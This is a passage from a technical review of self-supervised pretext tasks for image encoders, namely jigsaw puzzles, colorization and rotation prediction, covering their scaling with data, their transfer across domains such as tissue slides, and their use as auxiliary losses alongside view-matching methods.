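Misra and van der Maaten tested invariance most directly by measuring the distance between each photo's features and those of its shuffled copy. The distances were generally small for PIRL, while for jigsaw they were larger on average and much more spread out. This confirms that PIRL's training produced the intended invariance, but it can't show that invariance is why PIRL transfers better, since the loss trained those same two vectors to agree.

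It's also unclear what a jigsaw encoder records. The encoder processes each tile separately, and a tile looks the same wherever the program moves it, so the features of a single tile can't contain the order. They can contain clues to where in the photo the tile came from. Only the nine vectors together reveal the shuffling. This suggests another reading of PIRL. Its linear layer receives the tile vectors in random order and has to give nearly the same output every time, which is simple to achieve if each tile's features resemble those of the whole photo. PIRL would then teach the encoder to recognise a dog from a small piece of it, which is useful even without shuffling. Since PIRL did better with more orders, the shuffling probably contributes something as well.

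In *Equivariant Contrastive Learning*, Dangovski, Jing and colleagues (2021) ran a cleaner test on CIFAR-10, keeping the contrastive loss fixed and changing only what the network does with the transformation. They started from SimCLR with random crops only and added a second transformation, then either trained the features to ignore it or trained a small extra network to predict it from the features. For two-by-two jigsaws, as for rotations, ignoring the transformation made the features worse and predicting it made them better. For horizontal flips and greyscale, the results were reversed.

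With SimCLR's full set of augmentations, the linear probe scored 92.0% without rotation, 94.1% when the network predicted rotation, and 86.3% when the features had to stay the same under rotation. On ImageNet, predicting rotation raised accuracy by less, from 71.9% to 72.5% after 800 epochs.

This result is compatible with PIRL, which gained from ignoring both transformations, because the two experiments impose invariance differently. Dangovski and colleagues transformed every training view, so the encoder saw few intact, upright images in training but was tested on them. PIRL applies half of its loss to intact photos, and accuracy dropped when λ = 1 removed that half. It also feeds the encoder separate tiles instead of a scrambled picture. Dangovski and colleagues' result does undermine the general claim that predicting a transformation is bad for recognition, since it can help alongside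 a loss that already teaches the network to tell images apart. Too much invariance causes problems of its own, most clearly in view-matching methods.

Why predicting a transformation should help at all is a puzzle, since the program picks the rotation or the shuffle without regard to the class of the image. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Role of Equivariance in Self-supervised Learning*, pointed out that two independent facts can become informative about each other once their joint result is known. Rain and a bad road surface may be unrelated, but after a crash, learning that it rained makes the bad road a less likely cause. In the same way, once a network has a rotated image, knowing that it shows a dog makes the angle easier to work out. If A is the transformation, C the class and X the transformed image, the benefit is

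I(A; C | X) = H(A | X) − H(A | X, C)

where H is the uncertainty that remains about the transformation, first given the image alone and then given the image and its class. The benefit is large when the answer is hard to get without the class and much easier with it. As a check, Wang and colleagues trained a network to predict rotations while a second loss removed class information from its features, and its rotation accuracy fell.

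By this account, a covariant task may or may not teach classes. When they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with one transformation at a time, rotation and vertical flips led to linear probe scores above 60%, but jigsaw reached only 34%, hardly better than an untrained encoder. All of these tasks require covariant features, so covariance can't explain the difference. The jigsaw loss fell very quickly, which suggests that the network could solve the puzzles without knowing the class. Their encoder received the whole shuffled image, with the seams between tiles visible, whereas Noroozi and Favaro designed the original network to avoid this. The result is therefore better evidence about easy puzzles than about the original task.

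### When position is worth recording

Misra and van der Maaten conceded that covariance is useful for some tasks, such as predicting 3D correspondences (which points in two images show the same point on an object). Jigsaw features beat supervised ones in the surface-direction test by Goyal and colleagues, which is consistent with this.

Research in 2026 has returned to position prediction as an extra training objective. Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Perceive "Where"*, added the task of predicting the relative position and size of two crops of the same photo to existing methods. On ImageNet, linear probe accuracy rose from 44.6% to 52.6% for the masked-prediction method MAE, from 61.1% to 66.1% for MoCo v3 and from 72.8% to 73.0% for DINO. DINO, the strongest of the three, gained least and got slightly worse at recognising textures and handling corrupted images. Depth estimation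 improved for all three, most for DINO.

Shen and colleagues also tested the encoders on a nine-tile puzzle with 1,000 possible orders, adding a small module to predict the order from the features. Without the position task, MoCo v3 predicted the right order 69.9% of the time and DINO 88.5%, although both learn by matching views and neither had trained on puzzles. DINO was the best of the three unmodified encoders on both ImageNet and the puzzles, so features that work well for recognition can evidently still contain a lot of information about layout.

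Jigsaw puzzles have fallen out of favor as a standalone way to train image encoders. *Visual Jigsaw Post-Training Improves MLLMs* (2025) attributes this to supervision that is less dense than in rival methods and to poor scaling with larger data and models. The paper instead uses puzzles to further train language models that already take images as input. Puzzles suit these models because they can give the order of the pieces as text, which a program can check.

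## Colorization, and the attempt to rescue weak tasks with more data

The colour of a pixel often depends on what the photo shows, unlike the order of shuffled tiles. Colorization still came last of the three handcrafted tasks on the ImageNet probe with ResNet-50. Researchers first tried to improve the task, then trained models on colorization and jigsaw with far more photos.

### Predicting colour from lightness

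Zhang and colleagues used the Lab colour space, which stores lightness in one channel, L, and colour in two others, a and b. The obvious loss for predicting a and b from L is the squared error, but many objects come in several colours. An apple may be red, green or yellow, and the squared error is lowest at the average of these, so networks trained this way produce greyish pictures. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained the network to give each of the 313 colour bins a probability. The bins are small squares of the a–b plane that correspond to real colours. The loss is

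L = − Σ over pixels of v · Σ over bins q of Z_q log Ẑ_q

where Ẑ_q is the predicted probability of bin q and Z_q is the target. The target is soft, meaning that it is spread over the five bins nearest to the true colour, with more weight on the nearer ones. The factor v gives more weight to pixels with rare colours. Without it, the dull colours of clouds, pavements and walls would dominate the loss.

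The extra weight on rare colours made the pictures more convincing. When people saw a real photo next to a recoloured one, they mistook the recoloured one for the real one 32% of the time, against 25% without the weighting (50% would mean they couldn't tell them apart). The weighting doesn't seem to have improved the features. *Split-Brain Autoencoders* (Zhang, Isola and Efros, 2016) dropped both the soft targets and the weighting, and the best linear probe on Places205 rose from 30.3% to 32.1% with AlexNet.

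### What colour teaches and what the encoder misses

Colorization trains a network to link kinds of object to their typical colours, but an object's colour doesn't always indicate its class. Larsson, Maire and Shakhnarovich (2017), in *Colorization as a Proxy Task for Visual Understanding*, pointed out that a red car's training target is more similar to a red postbox's than to a blue car's.

To see how much arbitrary groupings hurt, Larsson and colleagues put the 1,000 ImageNet classes into random buckets, so that a golden retriever and a minibus might share a label. They trained a VGG-16 network (larger than AlexNet) on the bucket labels, then fine-tuned it for segmentation on Pascal VOC. After 20 epochs of pretraining, the network scored 62.0 with the true classes, 57.3 with 50 random buckets and 42.6 with 16. After 40 epochs, the bucket scores rose to 59.4 and 53.5. So a network can learn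 useful features from labels that make little sense, but it takes longer. Larsson and colleagues thought colorization also converged slowly but kept improving. The analogy is loose, because each random bucket still contains whole classes, while objects of the same class often differ in colour.

A second limitation is that the encoder never receives colour, because colour is what it has to predict. Zhang and colleagues estimated the effect by comparing colour and greyscale input for AlexNets trained on ImageNet labels and for AlexNets with untrained weights. Greyscale input lowered the probe's accuracy by about 6 points for both.

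Split-brain autoencoders address this by splitting the network lengthwise into two halves. One half predicts colour from lightness, and the other predicts lightness from colour. The encoder's features are the outputs of the two halves joined together. Each half still has to predict something it can't copy from its input, but together they take in both the lightness and the colour of the photo. The table shows the best layer's top-1 accuracy on the ImageNet probe, all with AlexNet-style networks.

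| Pretraining | Best layer (%) |
|---|---|
| ImageNet labels | 50.5 |
| Split-brain | 35.4 |
| Colorization | 33.1 |
| Two colorizers joined together | 32.2 |
| One network predicting in both directions | 24.4 |
| Lightness from colour | 23.9 |
| Reconstructing the whole photo | 20.1 |
| None (random features) | 17.1 |

The pair of colorizers is a control, showing that the gain came from the second half's different input and not just from joining two networks. Predicting lightness from colour is a poor task alone, but it adds something colorization lacks. The gain is only 2.3 points, though, and split-brain features still trail supervised ones by more than 15 points, so the missing colour input can't be the main reason colorization transfers poorly.

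Larsson and colleagues also tried restoring colour input after pretraining, by copying the first layer's greyscale filters to all three colour channels and fine-tuning. Colour improved the segmentation score of a network pretrained on ImageNet labels by 3 points. It did not help the colorization network, which scored 55.9 with colour and 56.0 without. View-matching methods can also lose colour information, through their augmentations.

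### A better recipe

Most early comparisons used AlexNet and fairly short training, and Larsson and colleagues suspected that these conditions made colorization look less effective than it was. Their network, like their earlier one in *Learning Representations for Automatic Colorization* (2016), predicted a histogram of nearby colours at each location. It reached a segmentation score of 52.9, compared with 48.0 for regression, although the two losses produced almost equally accurate colours. The score fell to 49.1 when the learning rate was not lowered during pretraining. Training for ten epochs, instead of the three used in these comparisons, raised the score from 52.9 to 56.0.

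Larger networks gained more from colorization pretraining. On a small ImageNet task with 100 labelled greyscale photos per class, it raised top-5 accuracy, the share of photos whose true class is among the network's five best guesses, by 9.1 points for AlexNet, 15.8 for VGG-16 and 20.6 for ResNet-152. The best ResNet-152, which trained for four months on one GPU, reached 60.0 on VOC segmentation, the best result at the time without ImageNet labels.

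They also found that pretraining VGG-16 on 100,000 labelled photos gave 57.1, about the same as pretraining it to colorize 3.7 million unlabelled ones. Colorization needed about 37 times as many photos for a similar result, which is inefficient if labelled photos are available, though unlabelled photos cost almost nothing.

Much of the score depended on fine-tuning. With every pretrained layer frozen, the colorization features scored 36.5 and the supervised ones 60.8. Fine-tuning every layer shrank the gap from 24 points to about 10. The colorization features also changed much more during fine-tuning than the supervised ones, and some ended up responding to entirely different things. Larsson and colleagues called the useful part of the representation partly *latent*, meaning that the network was not yet good but could easily be made so by fine-tuning.

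### A hundred million photos

If unlabelled photos are nearly free, a ratio of 37 to 1 is no great obstacle, as long as the features keep improving with more data. Goyal and colleagues tested whether they do, for colorization and jigsaw, by varying the amount of data, the network size and the difficulty of the pretext task. Their main source was YFCC-100M, a collection of 100 million Flickr photos, from which they drew random subsets of 1, 10 and 50 million. They froze each encoder and trained linear classifiers on its features to recognise objects in VOC07, the 2007 edition of Pascal VOC.

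The table gives the mean average precision for ResNet-50 at its best layer. For both tasks this was the fourth stage, because the features get worse in the last stage. Pretraining on ImageNet labels scored 88.0, and an untrained network scored 9.6.

| Pretext task | ImageNet, 1.28 million photos | Full ImageNet, 14 million | YFCC, 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorization | 55.6 | 66.1 | 67.2 |
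| Jigsaw | 64.5 | 71.9 | 71.0 |

Extra data improved colorization by 11.6 points and jigsaw by 6.5. But even with 100 million photos, networks trained on either task still scored well below one trained on 1.28 million labelled photos.

The runs in the table differ in both the amount and the kind of data. ImageNet photos mostly show single objects, as VOC photos do, while YFCC has more scenes. For jigsaw, pretraining on 14 million ImageNet photos matched pretraining on 100 million YFCC photos when tested on VOC07. On Places205, which consists of scene photos, one million YFCC photos were enough to match the 14 million from ImageNet. The best jigsaw run on YFCC also used harder puzzles than the ImageNet runs, with 10,000 possible orders instead of 5,000, so some of its gain may come from the harder puzzles.

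When Goyal and colleagues varied only the size of the YFCC subset, scores rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of photos, and jigsaw's curve began to flatten. In the table, jigsaw gains about 3.4 points for each tenfold increase in data. Even if that rate continued indefinitely, matching the supervised network would take something like ten trillion photos. This extrapolation is crude, given the mixture of photo types, but it suggests that more data alone is unlikely to close the gap.

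Network size mattered at least as much. Pretraining on 100 million photos instead of ImageNet gained AlexNet 1.9 points with jigsaw and 3.5 with colorization, a third or less of what ResNet-50 gained. A small network apparently can't make full use of the extra photos.

More data also changed the ranking of the two tasks on two of the three tests. With 14 million photos, colorization overtook jigsaw on the ImageNet probe, 49.4% to 46.3%, and with 100 million it was slightly ahead on Places205, 45.4% to 44.8%. Goyal and colleagues left colorization out of the experiment that combined all three factors because jigsaw did consistently better. That was true on VOC07 but seems less certain given the ImageNet and Places205 results.

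### Harder puzzles, harder colours

To make jigsaw harder, Goyal and colleagues lengthened the list of possible tile orders from 100 to 10,000. With a million YFCC photos, this added about 5 points on VOC07 for ResNet-50 and 1.9 for AlexNet. For colorization, they varied how many neighbouring bins the soft target is spread over. The score changed by about 2 points, with no clear trend.

Their explanation is that a colorizing network needs to know which colours go with which kinds of thing, and finer distinctions between colours add little to that. Telling apart more tile orders requires a network to record more of the photo's spatial structure, which may be useful for later tasks. They concluded that the self-supervised tasks of the time were "not 'hard' enough to take full advantage of large scale data" and did not seem to teach high-level semantic features well.

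Changing the number of color bins the network has to predict didn't help either. On Places205, the usual 313 bins and a slightly smaller set of 262 did best, while 968 and 76 did worse. Using more bins doesn't obviously make colorization harder, though, so this result may reflect that particular setting more than the task. When Goyal and colleagues cut each photo into 16 tiles instead of nine and kept the number of orders at 2,000, the puzzles presumably became harder, but jigsaw's best score on VOC07 fell from 64.1 to 49.8. This fits Noroozi and Favaro's earlier warning about ambiguity, because smaller pieces of a photo are harder to place.

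Video tasks show similarly mixed results. In *A Large-Scale Analysis on Contextual Self-Supervised Video Representation Learning*, Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2025) trained networks on three video tasks, each at three levels of difficulty, and tested the features on action recognition. With a medium-sized network, accuracy rose steadily from 38.9% to 46.2% as predicting the playback rate became harder. For rotation, it rose from 48.3% at the easiest level to 58.3%, then fell to 41.2% at the hardest. Putting clips in order worked best at its easiest level. The smaller network gained almost nothing from harder tasks. More pretraining videos helped five of the study's six tasks, while results for the sixth got slightly worse. Both studies agree that a harder task needs a larger network, but only some kinds of difficulty improve the results.

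### Good for geometry, in one case

Jigsaw did much better in Goyal and colleagues' surface-direction test. A network pretrained on jigsaw with 100 million photos predicted the surface direction to within 11.25 degrees for 44.6% of pixels, compared with 41.8% for one pretrained on Places205 scene labels and 36.1% for one pretrained on ImageNet labels.

They also used the frozen features to train an agent to navigate simulated buildings. With features from the third stage, the agent learned faster and earned more reward when the encoder had trained on jigsaw puzzles than when it had trained on ImageNet labels. With features from the last two stages, the two encoders did about equally well. Both tasks depend more on the layout of a scene than on the names of the objects in it.

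Colorization shows that handcrafted tasks aren't always good at geometry. Its features did worse than training from scratch at every dataset size. More data didn't help, with 32.4% of pixels within 11.25 degrees after 14 million photos and only 28.1% after 100 million. This makes sense because a wall has the same colour whichever way it faces, so training a network to colorize does little to make it record the wall's angle.

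Object detection, which involves both naming and locating objects, fell in between. With most of the network frozen, jigsaw features learned from the 14 million ImageNet photos scored 67.1 on VOC07, close to the supervised 68.5, while those learned from 100 million YFCC photos scored 62.3. Jigsaw did worst where labels were scarce, even though its main attraction is that it reduces the need for labels. With one labelled photo per class on Places205, it trailed supervised features by about 30 points, a wider gap than with the full set of labels.

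### Training on several tasks at once

If colorization and position tasks teach different things, one encoder could learn from both. Doersch and Zisserman tried this by sharing the first three blocks of a ResNet-101 between tasks and giving each task its own head. They kept the total computing time the same regardless of how many tasks a network trained on. Besides patch position and colorization, they used the Exemplar task and motion segmentation, in which the network predicts from a single video frame which pixels are about to move. The depth column gives the share of pixels whose predicted and true depths differ by a factor of less than 1.25.

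| Pretraining | ImageNet probe, top-5 (%) | VOC detection (mAP) | Depth (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch position | 59.2 | 66.8 | 80.5 |
| Colorization | 62.5 | 65.5 | 76.8 |
| Both | 66.6 | 68.8 | 79.9 |
| All four tasks | 69.3 | 70.5 | 79.3 |
| ImageNet labels | 85.1 | 74.2 | 80.1 |

Colorization beat patch position on ImageNet but lost to it on detection and depth, which matches the pattern in Goyal and colleagues' study. Training on both tasks beat training on either one alone on ImageNet and detection. On depth, patch position alone was best, though all the scores except colorization's were close. Training on all four tasks reduced the detection gap to supervised pretraining to less than 4 points, but the ImageNet gap was still about 16.

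When Doersch and Zisserman combined colorization with other tasks, it needed its own head of about 35 million weights, more than the whole shared encoder. With a smaller head, adding colorization made the results worse. They suspected that the shared layers had then stored knowledge about colour in place of other information. Giving the patch-position task the same greyscale input as colorization improved the ImageNet result slightly, from 66.6% to 68.1%, but did not help on detection or depth.

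Longer training didn't help every task. Exemplar's ImageNet score fell steadily as pretraining went on, perhaps because its features increasingly recorded textures and other details unrelated to class. *Quantitative Estimation of Target Task Performance from Unsupervised Pretext Task* (2025) reports a similar result on CIFAR-10, where further training strengthened a pretext task's effect, whether helpful or harmful.

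A pretext task can also be trained together with the downstream task. *Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2026) compares this joint training with pretraining followed by fine-tuning, using CrisisMMD, a dataset of social-media posts about natural disasters. With all the labels, joint training raised accuracy from 66.3% to 72.9% for colorization and from 71.7% to 75.1% for rotation, but lowered it from 79.4% to 74.1% for the view-matching method SimCLR. One plausible explanation is that the labels keep the encoder from learning irrelevant features from a weak pretext task, whereas a strong pretext task works better when the encoder is first trained on it alone.

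### Tasks that do repay more data

Goyal and colleagues hoped for pretext tasks complex enough to make use of huge datasets and large networks. View matching and masked prediction, which replaced the handcrafted tasks, come much closer to this. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained DINOv2-style encoders with 1 to 7 billion weights on 2 billion web images, without captions. They connected each frozen encoder to a language model and measured how well the pair answered questions about pictures. The average score rose almost in proportion to the logarithm of the encoder's size and showed no sign of levelling off at 7 billion weights. Encoders trained on the same images with captions mostly stopped improving after 3 billion weights.

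The masked-prediction method MAE improved with size in the same way up to 5 billion weights, the largest size tested. MAE is more similar to colorization than view matching is, since MAE and colorization both hide part of the input and predict it from the rest. MAE features were better than view-matching features for reading text and charts, but worse for other kinds of question. Some large systems use MAE only as a first step. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) follows it with training on hashtags and then on captions, so some of the supervision still comes from human-written text.

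The new tasks still need the right data. When Fan and colleagues pretrained on ImageNet alone, encoders with 2 and 3 billion weights did no better than one with 1 billion. Even with web images, the benefit of more data depended on the test. Scores on questions about spatial and visual detail stopped improving after about 2 billion training examples, while scores on questions about text and charts were still rising at 8 billion. On older benchmarks such as the ImageNet probe, larger encoders brought only modest gains.

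## Rotation and jigsaw on images they do not suit

Rotation prediction needs images with a right way up, and jigsaw puzzles need images whose parts have a usual arrangement. The ordinary photographs used in the experiments on scale usually have both properties, but many other kinds of image, such as microscope slides, have neither.

### Why rotation suits photographs

Gidaris and colleagues chose rotation because people tend to photograph things upright, so the angle of a rotated photo is usually clear. They noted that photos showing only round objects are an exception. Scale would have been a worse choice, because objects appear at all sizes and resizing an image leaves traces that a network can detect. Rotating an image by a multiple of 90 degrees only moves its pixels, so it leaves no such traces.

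"Unsupervised Representation Learning by Predicting Image Rotations" compares different sets of angles by training a CIFAR-10 classifier on the learned features. Accuracy was 89.1% with four angles, 88.5% with eight, 87.5% with only 0 and 180 degrees, and 85.5% with only 90 and 270 degrees. The paper suggests that two angles give the network too little to learn from, while eight are hard to tell apart. A network trained only on 90 and 270 degrees also never sees the upright images it must later classify.

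Rotation became famous for its result on Pascal VOC detection. After fine-tuning, an AlexNet pretrained on rotation reached a mean average precision of 54.4, compared with 56.8 for supervised pretraining and 53.2 for jigsaw. Rotation's lead was larger on VOC classification, where it scored 73.0 and the next best method, counting, scored 67.7. Counting did slightly better on the Places205 probe (36.3% to 35.1%), but rotation led on almost every other test and was the strongest handcrafted task of its time.

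### Sixteen datasets

All of these tests used photographs. Wallace and Hariharan (2020), in *Extending and Analyzing Self-Supervised Learning Across Domains*, compared pretext tasks on 16 very different datasets. They shrank every image to 64 by 64 pixels, pretrained a ResNet-26 on each dataset separately, and then trained a linear probe on the features, usually 256 numbers per image. Because the pretraining and test images came from the same dataset, poor results can't be due to unfamiliar images.

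They tested rotation, jigsaw with 2,000 tile orders, an autoencoder (which compresses an image and reconstructs it) and instance discrimination (called NPID in Misra and van der Maaten's comparison). The table gives downstream accuracy for rotation and jigsaw from runs where pretraining stopped once the network could solve the pretext task almost perfectly on its training images.

| Dataset | Group | Training images | Rotation (%) | Jigsaw (%) |
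|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | Internet | 20,000 | 87 | 67 |
| CIFAR-100 | Internet | 40,000 | 42 | 19 |
| Human actions | Internet | 9,300 | 42 | 25 |
| Flower species | Internet | 1,000 | 23 | 22 |
| Bird species | Internet | 8,300 | 12 | 9 |
| Aircraft models | Internet | 3,300 | 9 | 8 |
| Traffic signs | Symbolic | 21,000 | 82 | 68 |
| House numbers | Symbolic | 59,000 | 80 | 50 |
| Handwritten characters (Omniglot) | Symbolic | 19,000 | 46 | 18 |
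| Aerial land use | Scenes and textures | 1,500 | 70 | 57 |
| Indoor scenes | Scenes and textures | 11,000 | 42 | 33 |
| Textures | Scenes and textures | 1,900 | 15 | 15 |
| Skin lesions | Biological | 17,000 | 60 | 57 |
| Colon tissue | Biological | 3,000 | 57 | 79 |
| Breast tissue | Biological | 240 | 41 | 47 |
| Proteins in cells | Biological | 9,000 | 22 | 21 |

Rotation had the highest average of the four pretext methods on internet, symbolic, and scene and texture images. On biological images, instance discrimination did best, and rotation averaged less than an untrained network. Much of the gap between rotation and jigsaw on biological images comes from colon tissue. Without it, rotation averages about 41% and jigsaw about 42%.

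Rotation was most useful where labels were scarce. When Wallace and Hariharan pretrained on all the images but trained the classifier on only 10% of the labels, rotation matched or beat a fully supervised network on the internet group and on the scenes and textures. Autoencoding, the oldest and simplest of the four methods, did very well on the biological images in this setting.

No pretext method reached half the accuracy of supervised training on textures, proteins, birds or aircraft. Wallace and Hariharan found that the reasons differed between datasets.

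### Images with no right way up

The texture and protein datasets don't show objects with a recognisable shape. A close-up of a knitted surface looks much the same whichever way it is turned, and so does a microscope image of cells, so a network has no sensible way to predict the rotation. Jigsaw has a similar problem, because one tile of a texture looks much like any other. Wallace and Hariharan concluded that neither task can be solved on such images except through accidental cues in the data.

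They didn't directly test this hypothesis about why the features were poor, but it fits what they noticed during training. The networks tended to overfit the pretext task, particularly on biological, scene and texture images, as one would expect if memorising individual images were the only way to lower the loss.

Rotation's 70% on the aerial photographs, 13 points more than jigsaw, is harder to explain because a field seen from above has no obvious top. Shadows might reveal the angle if most of the photos were taken at similar times of day. Rotation's score was also unstable, dropping to 58% without early stopping.

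Rotation prediction can fail even on photographs of upright objects. *Learning to Stop Overthinking at Test Time* (2025) describes a network that processes an image repeatedly and uses rotation prediction to decide when to stop. This worked on a ship with many clear edges. On a very noisy picture of a cat, the network became steadily more confident in classifying it as a cat, but mostly predicted that the upright image was rotated by 270 degrees. In this example, recognising the object was not enough to predict its orientation.

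### Colon tissue and the hidden cue

Colon tissue on a slide has no right way up either, but the rotation network predicted the angle correctly on 95% of test images. However, a linear classifier trained on its features was less than 60% accurate, compared with about 79% on the features of an untrained network. This is a clear case of negative transfer, at least with a frozen encoder.

Wallace and Hariharan suspected that the network had found a cue unrelated to the tissue. To check, they looked up the images whose features were most similar to those of a given image. These neighbours looked reasonably alike for the other methods but varied wildly for rotation. Wallace and Hariharan did not identify the cue. As Gidaris and colleagues pointed out, turning an image by 90 degrees adds no traces, but anything in the image that already had a fixed direction, such as uneven lighting, turns with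 it and can reveal the angle. Minderer and colleagues' planted arrow worked the same way.

### Birds, aircraft and the wrong distinctions

Photos of birds and aircraft do have a right way up, so a network can solve both pretext tasks on them. The labels in these datasets are bird species or aircraft models, and telling those apart depends on small differences in colour, texture and shape. A network can tell that a bird is upside down without knowing what kind of bird it is.

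In the rotation network's features, the nearest neighbours of a bird photo were birds in the same pose but with completely different colours. The network had kept the information that helps to find the angle and lost much of what separates species. Jigsaw features showed a similar but weaker pattern, and also grouped photos with similarly cluttered backgrounds. Here the images suit the pretext task and only the downstream task is a bad match, so better photos of birds would probably not help much.

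Dataset size and image resolution may have contributed to the low scores. The aircraft dataset has only 3,300 training images, and plumage patterns lose detail at 64 by 64 pixels. But the supervised networks had the same disadvantages and still scored more than twice as high.

### Matching lines without reading characters

Omniglot is a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets. The jigsaw network picked the right order out of 2,000 for 77% of its shuffled characters, but a linear classifier on its features identified at most 27% of the characters in any run that Wallace and Hariharan reported, compared with 79% for supervised training. Shuffled drawings are easy to reassemble by joining the strokes at the edges of the tiles, without knowing which character they form.

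A small change in the training images could also make jigsaw much worse. Wallace and Hariharan normally mirrored half of the images at random. When they stopped, jigsaw's accuracy on house numbers fell from 55% to 26%. They suggested that mirroring had kept the network from using some simple cues. Without mirroring, rotation's accuracy hardly changed on house numbers and rose from 46% to 53% on Omniglot.

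### Training on half the classes

To find out when a pretext task forces a network to learn about classes, Wallace and Hariharan proposed a test that trains the network on images from only half of the classes in a dataset and then gives it the pretext task on all of them. They compared

generalisation = pretext accuracy on test images from all classes / pretext accuracy on new images from the training half

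with how well the ordinary rotation network did downstream, as a share of the supervised accuracy.

To tell whether a 7 in a photo of a house number is upside down, a network has to know what a 7 looks like, so one trained only on the digits 0 to 4 should struggle. A network that has learned to level an aircraft by its wings and tail should do just as well on an aircraft model it has never seen. The test is therefore based on the unusual prediction that the pretext task produces better features where it generalises *worse* to new classes.

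The prediction held for rotation, with a strong correlation across the datasets, but jigsaw showed none. On nearly every dataset, jigsaw networks solved puzzles from unseen classes almost as well as those from familiar ones, whether or not their features were good. Wallace and Hariharan suggested that the networks relied on low-level cues that work for any class, such as lines running across tiles, as well as on some knowledge of objects. Since the score was high almost everywhere, it could also do little to separate good features from bad.

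The test needs no labels for the downstream classifier, but splitting the dataset in half requires the class of each image, which limits the test's use for choosing a pretext task in advance. The test also doesn't apply to instance discrimination, which has no fixed set of answers and whose pretext loss did not correlate significantly with its downstream accuracy.

### Shuffled labels

Jigsaw features still did reasonably well on some datasets, such as traffic signs. One possible reason is that a task can produce features that spread images out so well that a linear classifier could fit almost any labels to them, meaningful or not. Wallace and Hariharan tested for this on each dataset by retraining the linear classifier on randomly shuffled training labels and comparing its fit to those labels with its fit to the true ones.

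The two were more closely related for jigsaw (a correlation of 0.59) than for instance discrimination (0.46) or rotation (0.45). They concluded that jigsaw succeeds more by producing general descriptions of images, and rotation more by capturing the classes. But with only 16 datasets, the difference between 0.59 and 0.45 could easily be chance. The breast tissue dataset also has fewer training images than feature dimensions, so a linear classifier can probably fit any labels assigned to them. The test measures accuracy only on the training images, so it can't show why the features work on new ones.

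They found somewhat better support for their view of jigsaw by counting the independent directions the features used. The ten most important directions held 92% of the variation in jigsaw features, compared with 82% for rotation. Larger datasets led to richer features for every method except jigsaw, as one would expect if jigsaw networks relied on a few simple cues that small datasets already contain.

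### Making up for what rotation ignores

Yamaguchi, Kanai and colleagues (2019), in *Image Enhanced Rotation Prediction for Self-Supervised Learning*, had already noticed that rotation teaches little about texture. Turning a photo of a cat changes the direction of its outline but leaves the look of its fur nearly the same. They kept the rotation task and gave the network a second transformation to recognise, one that alters appearance and leaves shapes in place. The best of the five they tried was solarization, which inverts the brightest pixels of an image. The program applies one of four rotations and one of four strengths of solarization to each photo, and the network predicts both. Its loss is

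L = α · L_rotation + (1 − α) · L_enhancement

where the training procedure adjusts the weight α as it goes.

Training a network to predict solarization raised the accuracy of a linear probe on CIFAR-100 from 43.0% to 49.0%. A network trained on solarized photos without having to predict the solarization scored 43.3%, so almost all of the gain came from the prediction rather than from more varied images.

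With ResNet-50, the combined task raised ImageNet probe accuracy from 42.2% to 51.5% and average precision on VOC detection from 51.1 to 53.6, above the 52.5 for supervised pretraining. The VOC gain shrank to 0.3 points when the detector trained on fewer labelled photos. On a dataset of textures, the combined task gave the best result of the self-supervised methods compared. However, this network was pretrained on ImageNet, whereas Wallace and Hariharan's learned from the textures themselves, so the result doesn't show that a second task would have fixed theirs.

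The *Survey on Self-supervised Representation Learning Using Image Transformations* (2022) describes a different repair, rotation feature decoupling, for photos that have no clear orientation. The method splits the features into two parts. One learns to predict the rotation, and training gives less weight to images whose rotation is ambiguous. The other learns to ignore the rotation and tell individual images apart. In Yamaguchi and colleagues' comparison, decoupling beat solarization by 6.1 points on the ResNet-50 ImageNet probe but was 0.8 points behind it on VOC detection.

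### Rotation as a helper

Rotation prediction has lasted longest as an addition to other tasks. Dangovski and colleagues found that it improved SimCLR, a view-matching method. In *Towards Efficient and Effective Self-Supervised Learning of Visual Representations* (2022), Addepalli, Bhogale and colleagues tried it with four view-matching methods and offered a different explanation for why it helps.

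In view matching, one crop of a photo may show a dog and the other only grass, and then the network learns from a misleading example. The angle of a rotation, on the other hand, is always correct, since the program chose it. Addepalli and colleagues therefore added the rotation loss to the view-matching loss, with a weight λ:

L = L_matching + λ · L_rotation

On CIFAR-100, rotation alone reached 50.9% accuracy on a linear probe. Adding it to BYOL, a view-matching method that doesn't need to compare different photos, raised BYOL's accuracy from 60.7% to 67.0%. The other three methods gained 2.4 to 7.1 points. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, adding either rotation or jigsaw raised BYOL's accuracy from 71.0% to 73.6%, although jigsaw alone reached only 42.0%. Adding both raised BYOL's accuracy to 74.7%.

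To check their explanation, they gave the network wrong angles for some of the photos. Most of the benefit disappeared once about 20% were wrong, though a small gain remained even at 60%. So correct labels seem to be the main reason rotation helps, but not the only one. The angle was also easier to predict from a supervised network's features than from BYOL's, which suggests that keeping some information about orientation helps with recognising objects in photos. The runs were fairly short. On the full ImageNet, rotation raised SwAV's accuracy by 2.4 points after 30 epochs of training.

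Large models that take both images and text now train on rotation prediction too. *V-GIFT* (2026) shows such a model a photo rotated by one of the four angles and has it reply with the number of degrees.

All of these experiments used photographs that mostly have a right way up. They show that a weak task can still be useful alongside a stronger one, but not what to do with images that have no orientation.

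### Tasks made for tissue

In *Self-Path*, Koohbanani, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2020) designed replacements for rotation prediction and jigsaw puzzles on tissue slides. They argued that predicting the rotation "would not make sense for pathology images", which have no overall orientation, and that jigsaw puzzles offer little because cells, unlike the parts of a dog, have no fixed arrangement.

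Pathologists look at slides under several magnifications, so in one of the new tasks the network predicted an image's magnification, from 5 to 40 times. In another, the magnification puzzle, it predicted the arrangement of four tiles of different magnifications in a two-by-two grid. In the third, it predicted how much of a blue dye, which mostly colours cell nuclei, each part of the image contained. Koohbanani and colleagues trained each task together with the cancer classifier instead of beforehand.

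The table shows results for finding tumours in lymph nodes when different shares of the slides are labelled. The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that the network rates a random tumour image above a random healthy one. Guessing would give 50%. Camelyon16 has slides from breast cancer patients, and LNM-OSCC has slides from mouth cancer patients.

| Added task | Camelyon16, 1% labelled | Camelyon16, 20% | LNM-OSCC, 1% | LNM-OSCC, 10% |
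|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3 | 92.1 | 73.4 | 86.3 |
| Rotation | 69.8 | 92.4 | 74.5 | 93.2 |
| Magnification | 77.5 | 93.4 | 76.3 | 92.5 |
| Magnification puzzle | 81.6 | 92.2 | 80.1 | 92.2 |
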